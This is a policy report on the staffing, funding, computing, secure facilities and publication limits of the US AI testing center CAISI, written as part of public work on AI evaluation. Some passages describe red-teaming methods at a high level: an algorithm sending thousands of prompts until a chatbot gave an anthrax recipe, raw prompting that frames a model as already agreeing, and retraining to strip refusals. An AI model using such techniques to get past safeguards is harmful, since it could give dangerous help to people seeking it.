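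The Economy Act lets one agency buy services from another, so a department that wanted a model tested could pay the Center to do it. Agencies could also lend staff. The institute considers these measures piecemeal and thinks they would not support even the limited center. They would also let the paying agencies set more of the Center's priorities.

**A NIST foundation.** A bill called the EPIC Act would create a nonprofit that could accept money from companies and philanthropies to support NIST's work. The institute wants the donations to fund fellowships and partnerships, while appropriations would still pay for the core testing. But AI developers would be obvious donors, and their money could weaken the Center's independence from them. Congress could reduce the conflict by barring donations from any company whose models the Center tests, but this would exclude some of the richest donors.

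OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the Center more money and support, according to ABC News. But a well-funded voluntary program could also help companies argue against compulsory rules.

### The case for restraint

Other organizations already do part of this work. Companies test their own models, METR and Epoch AI publish independent results, and the UK institute often tests the same models as the Center. The Institute for Progress accepts that much of the research on backdoors and resistance to attack can happen outside government. It also expects the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security to help build tests for weapons of mass destruction, which could mean the Center needs fewer people. If the Center builds its own version of everything, taxpayers will pay for some of the work twice.

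But some duplication is useful. DeepSeek's benchmarks suggested V4 was two months behind the American frontier, while the Center's suggested eight. Nobody would have seen that disagreement if the government had relied on DeepSeek's results. The security agencies cannot easily fill this role, because they keep most of their results secret. A sensible compromise would be to spot-check general benchmarks that others run and spend most of the Center's money on tests that need government expertise or private access to a model.

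More money would also not give the Center any power over developers who withhold models or officials who withhold reports.

NIST may not be able to spend a large increase quickly. Its AI programs as a whole received $51 million in 2025 but committed only $38 million that year. They had 81 authorized posts and the equivalent of 67 full-time staff. NIST expected to commit $70 million in 2026, more than that year's appropriation, so it was probably carrying money over. The figures don't show how much of the delay was at the Center, but they are a reason to prefer growth in stages, starting with the 34 posts in the 2027 request, over an immediate jump to $84 million.

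## Staff, pay and leadership

The 34 posts in the 2027 request would roughly double the Center's staff, which is probably about 30 people. NIST does not appear to publish a current headcount, so this estimate rests on two press reports. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by Transformer in July 2026, said the British institute had more than three times the Center's staff. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times story from May reprinted by the Indian Express, put the British staff at roughly 100. Together they suggest that the Center had at most about 33 people. That fits its budget, since $10 million a year pays for 22 to 28 people at the Institute for Progress's rates, and the modernization loan may have paid for a few more.

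The nearest official figure covers all of NIST's AI programs, which had the equivalent of 67 full-time staff in 2025. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported an unspecified number of departures from the Center, so the total may now be lower.

### Staff losses since early 2025

The staffing figures for NIST as a whole are better sourced. Zhang's *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (2026) uses data published by the government's human resources agency. Kevin Stine, director of the Information Technology Laboratory, gave his laboratory's numbers at an advisory board meeting in early 2026, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). A Cybersecurity Dive report on one of that laboratory's divisions relies on two unnamed people.

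| Part of NIST | Loss | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| All of NIST | More than 700 people, or 17% of the workforce | Official data for 2025 |
| Information Technology Laboratory | About 89 people, leaving 289 | Official's statement, early 2026 |
| Computer Security Division, within that laboratory | Its chief, two group leaders and about ten others | Press report |
| The Center | Some departures, number unknown | Press report, November 2026 |

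Only about 80 of the 700 left through the deferred resignation program, the administration's buyout, which let people resign and keep their full pay for some months, though the data might not yet include everyone who accepted. NIST completed no formal layoffs in 2025, so the rest left in other ways, such as ordinary resignation, retirement or dismissal. Zhang does not say how many left NIST in each way.

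The dismissals mostly affected people on probation, which typically covers an employee's first year. The administration fired such employees across the government in early 2025. A court later ruled the firings illegal but did not order agencies to rehire many of those people. Axios (2025) reported in February that the Commerce Department had not yet decided what to do with hundreds of NIST staff. The Center was then little more than a year old, so an unusually large share of its employees were probably on probation. There appears to be no official count of how many it lost.

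NIST also could not easily replace the people who left. The administration froze federal hiring in January 2025, and the freeze was still in force a year later with no end date. New hires at the science agencies in 2025 came to no more than 2% of their staff.

The Information Technology Laboratory, which runs the AI Technology Evaluation, seems to have lost a larger share of its staff than NIST as a whole. Its loss of 89 people was about 24% of a staff of roughly 378, assuming it hired hardly anyone. Stine said the laboratory would still "adequately resource" critical emerging technologies and the administration's priorities. AI falls into both categories, so the cuts may have fallen mainly on other work.

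### What the work needs people for

NIST's *Careers at CAISI* lists six teams at the Center: agent security, cyber, chemistry and biology, frontier assessment, real-world applications, and partnerships. The Center has about 30 employees, an average of five per team.

| Job | What software and AI models can do | What people mostly still do |
|---|---|---|
| Building tasks | Write code for test environments and produce variations of a task | Decide what the task should measure and check that it does so |
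| Getting a model's best performance | Try many prompts and settings | Work out why a model fails and design a better scaffold |
| Reading transcripts | Flag suspicious ones | Confirm the flagged cases and look for new kinds of shortcut |
| Probing safeguards | Send thousands of versions of a request | Find a promising weakness and judge how harmful an answer is |
| Briefing agencies | Draft reports and charts | Explain what a result means for a particular agency and answer questions |

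AI would probably save the most staff time by reading transcripts. If the Center ran the 285 challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond once on each of four models, it would have 1,140 transcripts. At 20 minutes each, one person would need 380 hours, or more than nine weeks, to read them all. If AI reviewers flagged 5% of them, that person could check the 57 flagged transcripts in 19 hours. Reading a sample of the others would add a little time. The Institute for Progress points out that even a correct answer needs checking, since a model may have reached it by brute force, and that a wrong answer may come from a faulty question.

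New York Times reporters watched four experts at the British institute test a chatbot by hand and with an algorithm. The experts chose to seek the ingredients of anthrax and asked for them in various ways. When the chatbot refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and a recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from a new version of ChatGPT.

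Briefing officials is harder to hand over to an AI model. NIST has advertised for a senior cyber specialist who can turn technical results into risk briefings for senior officials. A model can write the first draft, but an official deciding how to respond to a dangerous model will want to question someone who knows how the Center ran the test and how far to trust the results.

Automation also takes staff to set up. NIST has been trying to automate part of its program for validating encryption products, where employees used to read hundreds of pages of documents for each product. David Hawes, who manages the program, suggested that the automation could be difficult with his remaining staff.

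### Pay and clearances

In 2025 the maximum on the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington was $195,200. NIST has its own pay system, which ties pay to performance, but its job advertisements for the Center have the same maximum. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* offered an AI research scientist between $120,579 and $195,200 in December 2025. Two months later, NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) offered between $121,785 and $197,200, about 1% more at each end.

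Leading AI companies often pay experienced researchers several times as much, partly in shares. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. The pay ceiling has not kept out every strong candidate. Transformer described the Center's technical staff as among the best in Washington. It identified Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI, as the Center's head of AI safety. Low pay probably mainly limits how many such people the Center can hire and how long they stay.

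Several exceptions to the usual rules are available:

- **Direct hiring.** NIST can skip the usual ranking of applicants, and the preference for military veterans, in occupations where it has a "severe shortage of candidates". This makes hiring faster but does not raise the pay.
- **Senior scientific posts and the excepted service.** These let an agency pay some people more than the ordinary ceiling. The Institute for Progress thinks the Center needs them for its senior researchers and team leaders.
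- **Borrowed staff.** The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities, some nonprofits and state governments lend employees to federal agencies. Other agencies can also lend staff without charge.

Job security is also weak. According to the job notice for NIST's frontier assessment team, new employees may have to serve a one-year trial period, after which their employment ends automatically unless they receive written certification that keeping them "advances the public interest". Someone who left a secure job at an AI company would be taking a considerable risk as well as a pay cut.

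Every job at the Center requires US citizenship, which excludes many foreign AI researchers at American universities and companies. The British institute recruits more widely. Xander Davies, the American who leads the team that got the anthrax recipe, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

The senior cyber post also requires a current top secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence, because the work starts with classified material. Few people at AI companies hold one, and most who do have worked for the military, an intelligence agency or one of their contractors. The Center therefore has to compete with those employers for people who understand both hacking and AI. The frontier assessment notice does not mention a clearance, so that job has a much larger group of candidates.

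Delays in getting clearances are common in government. About 250 prospective employees of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, were waiting for clearances in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences*. CISA had lost about a third of its staff, but it then waived its hiring limits, added more than 200 people and planned to add over 400 more. By contrast, none of the Center's six teams is hiring, according to its careers page, which NIST updated on September 30.

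### The call for outside experts

Nine months earlier, on December 19, 2025, the Center had published NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. It invited software engineers, AI researchers, cyber experts and biologists to register their interest in a federal job, a guest researcher arrangement or a collaboration through a nonprofit. The form was not a job application. The Center was also advertising the AI research scientist post then, which closed on December 29.

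The other two routes avoid the pay ceiling because a guest researcher's own institution can keep paying them. One nonprofit partner, OpenMined, is studying private evaluations with the Center. The real-world applications team also takes postdoctoral researchers through a National Academies program.

Borrowed staff can have divided loyalties. A guest from a university may depend on a developer for research grants or free computing, and will probably want that support to continue after returning. A guest from an AI company could learn about a rival's unreleased model. A nonprofit may share donors with the companies whose models it helps to test. These conflicts of interest give critics a reason to doubt the results, though they don't mean that a particular guest will be biased.

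Similar doubts arose during the Biden administration, when the senior minority member of the Senate Commerce Committee asked the Commerce Secretary how the department was staffing its AI work.

Permanent employees can have conflicts of interest too. The Center's recruits must file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year after that, and federal law generally bars employees from working on matters that affect their own finances. A researcher who still holds shares in OpenAI might have to sell them or stay away from tests of its models, which would leave a team of five with four people for those tests.

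Kratsios wants the Center to attract talented people for "tours of duty". They would bring recent knowledge of how the companies work, which is hard to get any other way. But someone on a two-year tour may be testing the products of a future employer. The Center could easily keep them off tests of a former employer's models, though it is harder to know where they will apply next.

### The changes of director in 2026

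The Center has had three heads since April 2026. The Commerce Department first chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He held the job for four days, according to Transformer.

Accounts of Burns's removal differ. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department selected someone else while Burns was still onboarding. A department official thanked him and said it had decided to move in a different direction. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story from June, reported that the White House abruptly asked him to resign. Some officials thought this was because of the administration's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. Transformer also reported that the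 White House stepped in. The White House's involvement is fairly well supported, but the evidence for its motive is what unnamed officials believed.

Chris Fall replaced Burns. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during the first Trump administration and later spent three years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Just before taking the job, he was an adviser to the deputy Commerce Secretary.

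On July 20 the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning after three months. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. The department's April statement had called him the "next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, but didn't mention that the appointment was temporary. In an August letter, Representative Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Secretary to justify the removal of Fall and Burns (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). But the evidence that the White House forced Fall out is much weaker than the evidence that it forced out Burns.

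Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been acting director of the Center since then. NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation as its director only two weeks earlier. He was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University. NIST itself had been short of permanent leaders. In June 2025 it had an acting director and acting officials in six other senior posts, including chief financial officer and chief counsel, according to slides prepared for its advisory committee (NIST, 2025).

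In July the department expected to name a permanent director of the Center "in the coming weeks". On November 8, the Associated Press reported that the post was still vacant. NIST does not appear to have announced an appointment since.

### Effects on testing

NIST has acknowledged that staff losses slowed its encryption program. A review found that 30 recent validations took an average of 348 days. The program had cut its backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, but Hawes said it had done so "in spite of the loss" of staff and that the queue would be shorter without those losses. NIST does not appear to have published a similar account for its AI tests.

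AI testing appears to have continued through the changes of director. The Wall Street Journal reported in June that the Center was still evaluating models internally, and two people familiar with its work told Transformer the same in July. The Center finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 twelve days before Fall's resignation became public, and it published its assessment of GLM-5.3 under Raman in September. It may have tested fewer models than it would have with a stable staff, but outsiders cannot check this.

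Khanna argued in a letter that unstable leadership left the government less able to assess propaganda in Chinese models. Fall's resignation is an unlikely cause, because the Center had dropped its censorship measure from its reports by May 1, soon after Fall arrived. The December call for experts listed "measuring foreign political bias in models" among the Center's projects, but the careers page in September did not. This looks more like a change of priorities than a shortage of people, though a small staff has to drop some work whenever it takes on more.

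A comparison with Britain gives stronger evidence that staff size matters. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had discovered but none that the Center had. The British institute has more than three times as many staff, which would help explain the difference. But the Center might also have reported its findings confidentially or spent its time on other kinds of tests.

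The effect of Burns's removal on recruitment is harder to measure. Only a few companies build frontier models, so many of the best-qualified candidates have worked at Anthropic, and they now have reason to fear that they could lose the job for having worked there. Transformer suggested that establishing the Center in law would make it more stable, which might help it recruit.

The Center may also lose some of its most experienced staff to the White House. In October the administration planned to move three of the Center's senior officials there, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited the news site The Information. Those three would be about a tenth of the Center's staff, and probably a much larger share of the people able to run it without a permanent director.

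## Computing, secure rooms and buildings

The Center needs powerful computers to run open-weight models, and any test that uses secret material also needs a room and a network approved for it. The condition of NIST's buildings probably matters much less to the Center, because it ran its published model evaluations on rented computers or through the developers' services.

### Computing

The Center needs relatively little computing to test a closed model. The model runs on servers that the developer or a cloud company provides, so the Center mainly needs machines for the agent's tools and for grading. When the Center tests its own copy of an open-weight model, it also has to supply the computing to run the model. It rented Nvidia H200 and B200 chips for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it also used the newer B300 for GLM-5.2.

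Memory is the main reason one chip isn't enough. The computer has to keep a model's weights in fast memory because it uses them again for every token it generates. Many large models use only a small part of their weights for any one token, but the next token may require a different part, so all the weights have to stay in fast memory.

A model with one trillion weights, roughly the scale of the leading Chinese open-weight models, takes up 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits, or one byte, per weight. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs eight of them, or 15 at 16 bits per weight. The B300 has about twice the memory of an H200, so four could hold the 8-bit version. The Center ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits, which halved the memory needed for its weights compared with 16 bits.

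The chips also have to store data the model computes from the text it has processed so far, called the key-value cache. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, which leaves 128 gigabytes for the cache once the weights are loaded. Each task in progress uses some of that memory, and a long agent task uses a lot. To run hundreds of tasks in a few days, a tester may need several copies of the model, each on its own set of chips.

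In August 2026 NIST ordered four servers built around B300 chips for $2.19 million, or about $547,000 each, according to HigherGov (2026), a website that tracks federal contracts. The record doesn't include the servers' purpose or any connection to the Center. Under the Institute for Progress's formula for computing costs, a center with a $10 million budget would get about $680,000 a year for computing, enough to buy one such server. Renting makes more sense for a small unit that needs many chips for a few weeks after a major release and far fewer at other times.

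### What a token limit hides

The Center also limits how much computing a model can use on each task. In its evaluations of V4 and GLM-5.2, the limit was 1 million weighted tokens for PortBench and the hacking challenges, and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. ExploitBench had a limit of 300 messages instead.

A model that would have found the answer just after reaching the token limit gets the same score as one that was nowhere near finding it. In a hacking challenge, letting the same attempt continue can't lower the score, because a model keeps any flag it has already found. The score is therefore a lower bound on what the model could do with more tokens. It may understate the strongest models the most, if they can keep making progress on a problem after weaker ones get stuck.

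The Center acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers'. It lists its token limit, prompt and scaffold as likely reasons, but doesn't estimate how much each contributes. It could measure the token limit's effect by giving the models more tokens on a sample of tasks and plotting their success rate against the number of tokens. If the curve were still rising at the usual limit, the published score would be too low. The reports on V4 and GLM-5.2 don't include such a curve.

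Cost alone doesn't explain the token limit for a cheap model. At DeepSeek's price of $3.48 per million output tokens, a model that used its full limit on output would cost $3.48 per task, or about $990 for all 285 challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond. A limit ten times higher would raise the total to about $9,900. More expensive models, repeated runs and other benchmarks would increase the cost further.

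Time may be a bigger constraint. A model that writes 50 tokens a second takes about five and a half hours to write 1 million tokens, and more than two days to write 10 million. Testers can run many tasks at once, but they can't easily speed up a single long one. This is a particular problem before a release, when testers may have only brief access to the model.

Equal limits work better for comparing models than for estimating danger, because a criminal group or foreign intelligence agency trying to break into one valuable target could spend far more than the Center spends on a task.

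### The search for a hosting company

On February 24, 2026, NIST asked companies whether they could host open-weight models for the Center. *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026) was a "sources sought" notice, which agencies use to gather information before deciding what to buy. NIST wanted a host that could start running new models within a few business days of their release, expand capacity quickly without requiring the Center to reserve it all in advance, and check that each model was working correctly.

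NIST also required that the host keep no record of what the Center sent to a model or what the model replied. Otherwise the questions in a private benchmark such as PortBench could remain on a company's servers, where an employee or a hacker might find them.

NIST published a longer list of requirements on March 10. Two of the additions would allow kinds of testing that an ordinary customer service may not:

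- **Raw prompting.** A chat service normally wraps each message in markers that tell the model who is speaking. Without them, testers can see how the model continues any text, including text that makes it look as though the model has already agreed to a harmful request.
- **Direct access to the chips.** The Center could run any program on them, including one that retrains a model to remove its refusals.

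The revised notice also required the host to keep all equipment and data in the United States and to follow NIST's security rules for controlled unclassified information. These rules protect sensitive material but don't make a system suitable for classified tests.

NIST expected to request price quotes by the end of March and to award a contract by the end of June. It doesn't appear to have published either a request or an award. The notice asked companies which existing government contracts they could sell through, so NIST may have placed an order that is hard to trace. Either way, the Center was able to run GLM-5.2 on its own rented servers by early July.

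Faster hosting would help most in the first days after a release, but the Center would still need time to run the tests, check the results and write the report.

### Secure rooms

A test needs a classified setting if its questions, answer key or results contain secrets. The table shows how a test's material limits where it can run.

| Test material | Example | Where the test can run |
|---|---|---|
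| Public | SWE-Bench Verified | Any suitable server, including the developer's |
| Private | PortBench | A server whose operator the Center trusts not to keep the questions |
| Controlled unclassified information | Data in the AI Technology Evaluation | A system with the required security controls |
| Classified | The government's cyber tests under Executive Order 14409 | A system approved for classified information, used by cleared staff |

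Staff work with the most sensitive material in rooms where phones are banned and outsiders can't listen in. Their computers are on networks separate from the public internet, so a tester can't send a classified question to a model on a developer's ordinary servers. The model has to run on the separate network instead.

With an open-weight model, an agency can copy the weights onto its own classified system if the system has enough AI chips. With a closed model, the developer has to agree to install a copy there. Some companies are already preparing to work on such systems. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that the Defense Department had signed contracts to use AI products on networks that can store classified information. One supplier was SpaceX, which had merged with xAI. That same month, xAI agreed to testing by the Center. Installing a finished product for military users is a smaller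 step than installing an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, but it requires solving some of the same technical problems.

The Department of Commerce did not explain why the Center's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations. A likely reason is that other agencies already have the classified information, cleared specialists and secure rooms, while NIST's strength is in methods it can publish. The mandate does not prohibit the Center's staff from joining a classified test that another agency leads. NIST's May 2026 agreements with developers support classified testing, but the agency has not said publicly whether the Center has secure rooms of its own.

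The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop the classified cyber tests. They must consult the Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST, but the order doesn't assign the Center to build or run the tests.

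The Energy Department's laboratories have knowledge of nuclear weapons that the Center can't replace. Their weapons scientists can write realistic questions and recognize dangerous answers, and they have classified computers. The Center can call on the laboratories through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST and the department's Office of Science also signed an agreement in 2026, but it is about using AI for research in areas such as biotechnology, quantum science and materials. In its August announcement, NIST didn't mention testing frontier models or sharing secure facilities.

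NIST also buys expertise. In August 2025 it hired Battelle, a nonprofit research organization that helps run several Energy Department laboratories, for chemical and biological tests of AI models, according to NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025).

Additional secure space already exists at government-funded research centers run by outside organizations. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed that the Defense Department use such centers as outside assessors of the classified cyber tests. It named four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which have secure facilities and technical staff. The federation accepted that another assessor would add time and cost.

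Borrowing rooms and experts is much cheaper than building a secure facility for about 30 people, but the Center then has to wait for other agencies to make time for its tests. Its uncleared staff may also learn only that a model did worryingly well, without seeing which questions it answered. That would do little to help them write better unclassified questions.

### The buildings at Gaithersburg and Boulder

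NIST has two main campuses, in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and Boulder, Colorado. In its fiscal 2021 spending law, Congress asked for an independent study of their facility needs. The study, the National Academies' *Technical Assessment of the Capital Facility Needs* (2023), found that 63% of the research facilities and 69% of the other facilities did not meet the Commerce Department's standard for acceptable condition. For at least five years, NIST's risk office had ranked the buildings as the greatest risk to the agency's mission.

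Many of NIST's buildings date from the 1950s and 1960s. Nextgov's *NIST Facilities ‘Well Overdue’ for Modernization, Report Says* (2023) reported problems including unreliable power and poor climate control. These problems are serious for a measurement laboratory. The National Academies' *Deficient Facilities Adversely Affect National Institute of Standards and Technology’s Mission* (2023) explains that accurate measurement can require extremely precise control of temperature, humidity, vibration and sound.

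The study found that failures in the buildings routinely disrupted research. It also found substantial delays to important national security work, according to MeriTalk. A later National Academies report found that the physics laboratories in Boulder needed hundreds of millions of dollars for repairs and modernization, according to FacilitiesNet's *Maintenance Woes Hamper NIST Laboratories*.

Three figures show the size of the repair backlog:

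- In February 2020 Vaughn (2020), in *NIST Facilities Master Plan and Update Ongoing Projects*, put it at $774.4 million and expected it to grow as NIST finished its inspections.
- By February 2023 it was $834 million, according to Federal News Network's *Leaky roofs, power outages are symptoms of deferred maintenance at NIST*.
- In March 2026 Vanek (2026), in *NIST Facilities and Boulder Campus Wildfire Preparedness*, gave a figure of $678 million for "mission-critical" maintenance.

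The last figure covers a first group of essential projects, so it doesn't show that the backlog has shrunk. Vanek, NIST's acting head of management resources, also described a "multi-billion dollar" gap in modernization. Thomas (2023) reports in *Study sounds alarm on decaying NIST facilities* that the National Academies had supported a plan to more than triple NIST's construction and maintenance budget. By 2026, NIST said its priority was to make selected upgrades with its existing construction money.

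Other federal agencies have the same problem. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, added the condition of federal buildings to its list of high-risk problems. It found that the government's repair backlog had more than doubled between fiscal 2017 and 2024. That finding covers federal buildings in general, not the NIST campuses specifically.

None of these findings shows that the buildings have delayed or spoiled an AI test. A leaking roof in Gaithersburg doesn't affect a model running in a commercial data center, and vibration that ruins a physics experiment doesn't change the results of a multiple-choice benchmark. A power cut could stop staff from working on campus, but they could probably restart a test in the cloud afterward.

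The buildings could matter more if NIST changed how it tests. Servers on campus would need reliable electricity and cooling. A trial of whether AI helps people do laboratory biology would need working laboratories, and classified tests on campus would need secure rooms. In each case, the Center could pay to use another organization's space instead.

### A proposed national AI laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that expanding the Center would not be enough. It proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a new federally funded research and development center. The government pays for such a center and sets its goals, while a university, nonprofit or company runs it, as the California Institute of Technology does with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

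The main benefit would be in hiring, because the laboratory's researchers would not be civil servants and the usual federal pay limits would not apply. The federation says that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the federal maximum, and senior researchers five times as much or more. It doesn't expect the laboratory to match every offer, but thinks some researchers would accept less money for the freedom to publish and to choose important problems.

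The laboratory would do both long-term research on how to predict a model's behavior and quick evaluations of new models. It would look for backdoors and other security flaws, develop methods for international standards, and advise Commerce on which models or chips might need export controls. The Center would continue to coordinate standards and would help oversee the laboratory.

The federation describes two sizes. The smaller would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost "a few tens of millions of dollars per year", which is in the same range as the administration's whole $27 million request for the Center in 2027. The federation compares the larger to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million a year.

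That comparison probably makes a large AI laboratory look cheaper than it would be. The institute's budget is about $186,000 per employee, and that covers all its other expenses as well as staff. At the Institute for Progress's full-cost figure of about $454,000 per person, $130 million would pay for fewer than 300 people. Higher salaries, which are the plan's main attraction, would reduce the number further.

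The federation expects computing for evaluations to cost only millions of dollars a year, because the laboratory would mostly study models that others had already trained. Its list of costs includes chips or cloud services and office space but not secure rooms, although the federation says some staff may need security clearances. Classified work would therefore need extra money or borrowed space.

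Setting up the laboratory would also be slow. Recent centers of this kind have taken about 18 months from the first announcement, and Commerce would have to show beforehand that no existing organization could meet the need. The federation argues that existing centers do not meet it because they focus on other work. For example, the Software Engineering Institute concentrates on defense, and Commerce's own center, which MITRE runs, concentrates on cybersecurity. But the federation later proposed using the Software Engineering Institute and similar centers to assess classified AI tests, which suggests that they could do at least part of the work sooner.

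Commerce would also need enough expertise of its own to judge the laboratory's work, so the plan depends on keeping a capable Center even if most of the new researchers work elsewhere.

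## Who decides what is tested and what is published

In 2026, decisions about testing AI models moved away from the Center and toward the White House and the security agencies. An executive order in June assigned the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are good enough at hacking to need early government review. Within days, White House officials told the Center to stop publishing its model assessments, but it has published three since then.

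### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. It gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to create classified tests of cyber ability and a voluntary framework for early access to the most capable models. Under the text in the Federal Register, the process has five steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) design the tests and maintain them. They consult the National Cyber Director, who advises the President on cybersecurity, as well as the White House science adviser and the Secretary of Commerce, who acts through the director of NIST.
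2. The agencies set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Department of War.
3. A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
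5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order's wording on the threshold is ambiguous. It first tells the three agencies to determine the threshold, then gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. That phrase could mean the threshold, the decision about a particular model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists reads it as both. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) also leaves some doubt about who runs the tests. It describes a process "against which industry may assess their models", so developers may run some of the tests themselves.

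An earlier draft of the executive order asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Thirty days is enough for a standard set of tests. The Center finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 in 22 days, starting from weights that anyone could download. But 30 days leaves little time to find a fault, wait for the developer to fix it and test again. The UK institute's work with OpenAI on GPT-5's biological safeguards took about three months.

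The order gives NIST a small role. The agencies must consult Commerce, through NIST's director, when they design the tests and the framework, but NIST is not among the bodies the NSA director must consult before making a determination. The order does not mention the Center. Some administration officials thought the order directed a new group to do work the Center was already doing, according to the Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. The Center can still test the same models under its own agreements. Its tests also cover chemistry and biology, which the order leaves out.

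The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several other gaps in the order. The order does not define "covered frontier model" and provides no new money. A dangerous model could also go undetected if its developer declined to take part, the agencies drew the criteria too narrowly, or the review was too short.

### The deleted announcement and the June instruction

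White House officials had already intervened in the Center's publications before Trump signed the order. In May they told the Center to take down its announcement of new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI while they finished the order, the Wall Street Journal reported. The Commerce Department did not explain the removal, according to Transformer. Nothing suggests that the agreements themselves ended.

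By June 9, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials had told the Center to stop publishing model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. The Wall Street Journal's account in Hindustan Times relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The administration has not published the instruction, so outsiders don't know exactly what it covered or whether it had an end date. Some officials took the instruction as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said only that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

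A few days later, the Commerce Department showed that the government could restrict access to a model without the Center. On June 12 it directed Anthropic to block access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The department cited an undisclosed national security concern, apparently a narrow jailbreak. It let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to a letter that the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) released. OpenAI also limited access to its new GPT-5.6 on June 26, after talks with the administration.

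Section 3 of the executive order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. The department used export-control law instead, so developers may reasonably wonder how voluntary the new framework is.

The Center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and the Center's director, Chris Fall, was briefed on the model's abilities. Transformer concluded that these evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a contest between the President's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

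### What "stopped publishing" means

The table lists the main items that NIST has released since the June instruction. In November the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that the Center "has stopped publishing its research", which is wrong if taken literally.

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Part of NIST |
|---|---|---|
| July 17 | Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | The Center |
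| July 23, updated August 12 | Cyber tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 | The Center, with the UK institute |
| Late July | Launch of the AI Technology Evaluation | Information Technology Laboratory |
| September 17 | Assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities | The Center |
| November 24 | Draft guide to uplift studies | The Center |

The Center published one assessment in the first five months of 2026 and three, all of Chinese models, between July and September. It has not published a full report on a new American model since December 2024, so that gap began before the June instruction.

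At least three explanations could reconcile the instruction with the later reports. Officials may have quietly withdrawn the instruction, they may approve reports one at a time, or they may have meant it mainly for American models. The halt may also have ended when the new framework was ready, but the GLM-5.2 report makes this less likely. CAISI released that report two weeks before the framework's deadline and only nine days after finishing the assessment.

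The Information Technology Laboratory's programs provide little evidence about the halt, because the instruction was about the Center's assessments. Kelley reported the launch of the AI Technology Evaluation while the halt was apparently still in force. Guidance on how to run a study is also easier to release than a test result, because it reveals nothing about a particular company's product.

The reports on Chinese models contain some American results. In the Kimi K3 study, UK AISI and CAISI tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of 10 attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven of 10. Readers can learn from these results that leading American models are better at hacking than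 Chinese ones.

The study includes American models only for comparison. The testers had turned off the filters on these models, and the study does not report how well the filters work when they are on. If the Center keeps publishing reports only on foreign models, the public will see a detailed list of faults in the safeguards of Chinese models and very little about faults in those of American models, which far more Americans probably use.

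The Center does not appear to have published another model assessment in the roughly 11 weeks since September 17. About the same amount of time passed between its reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, so it is too early to treat the pause as a second halt.

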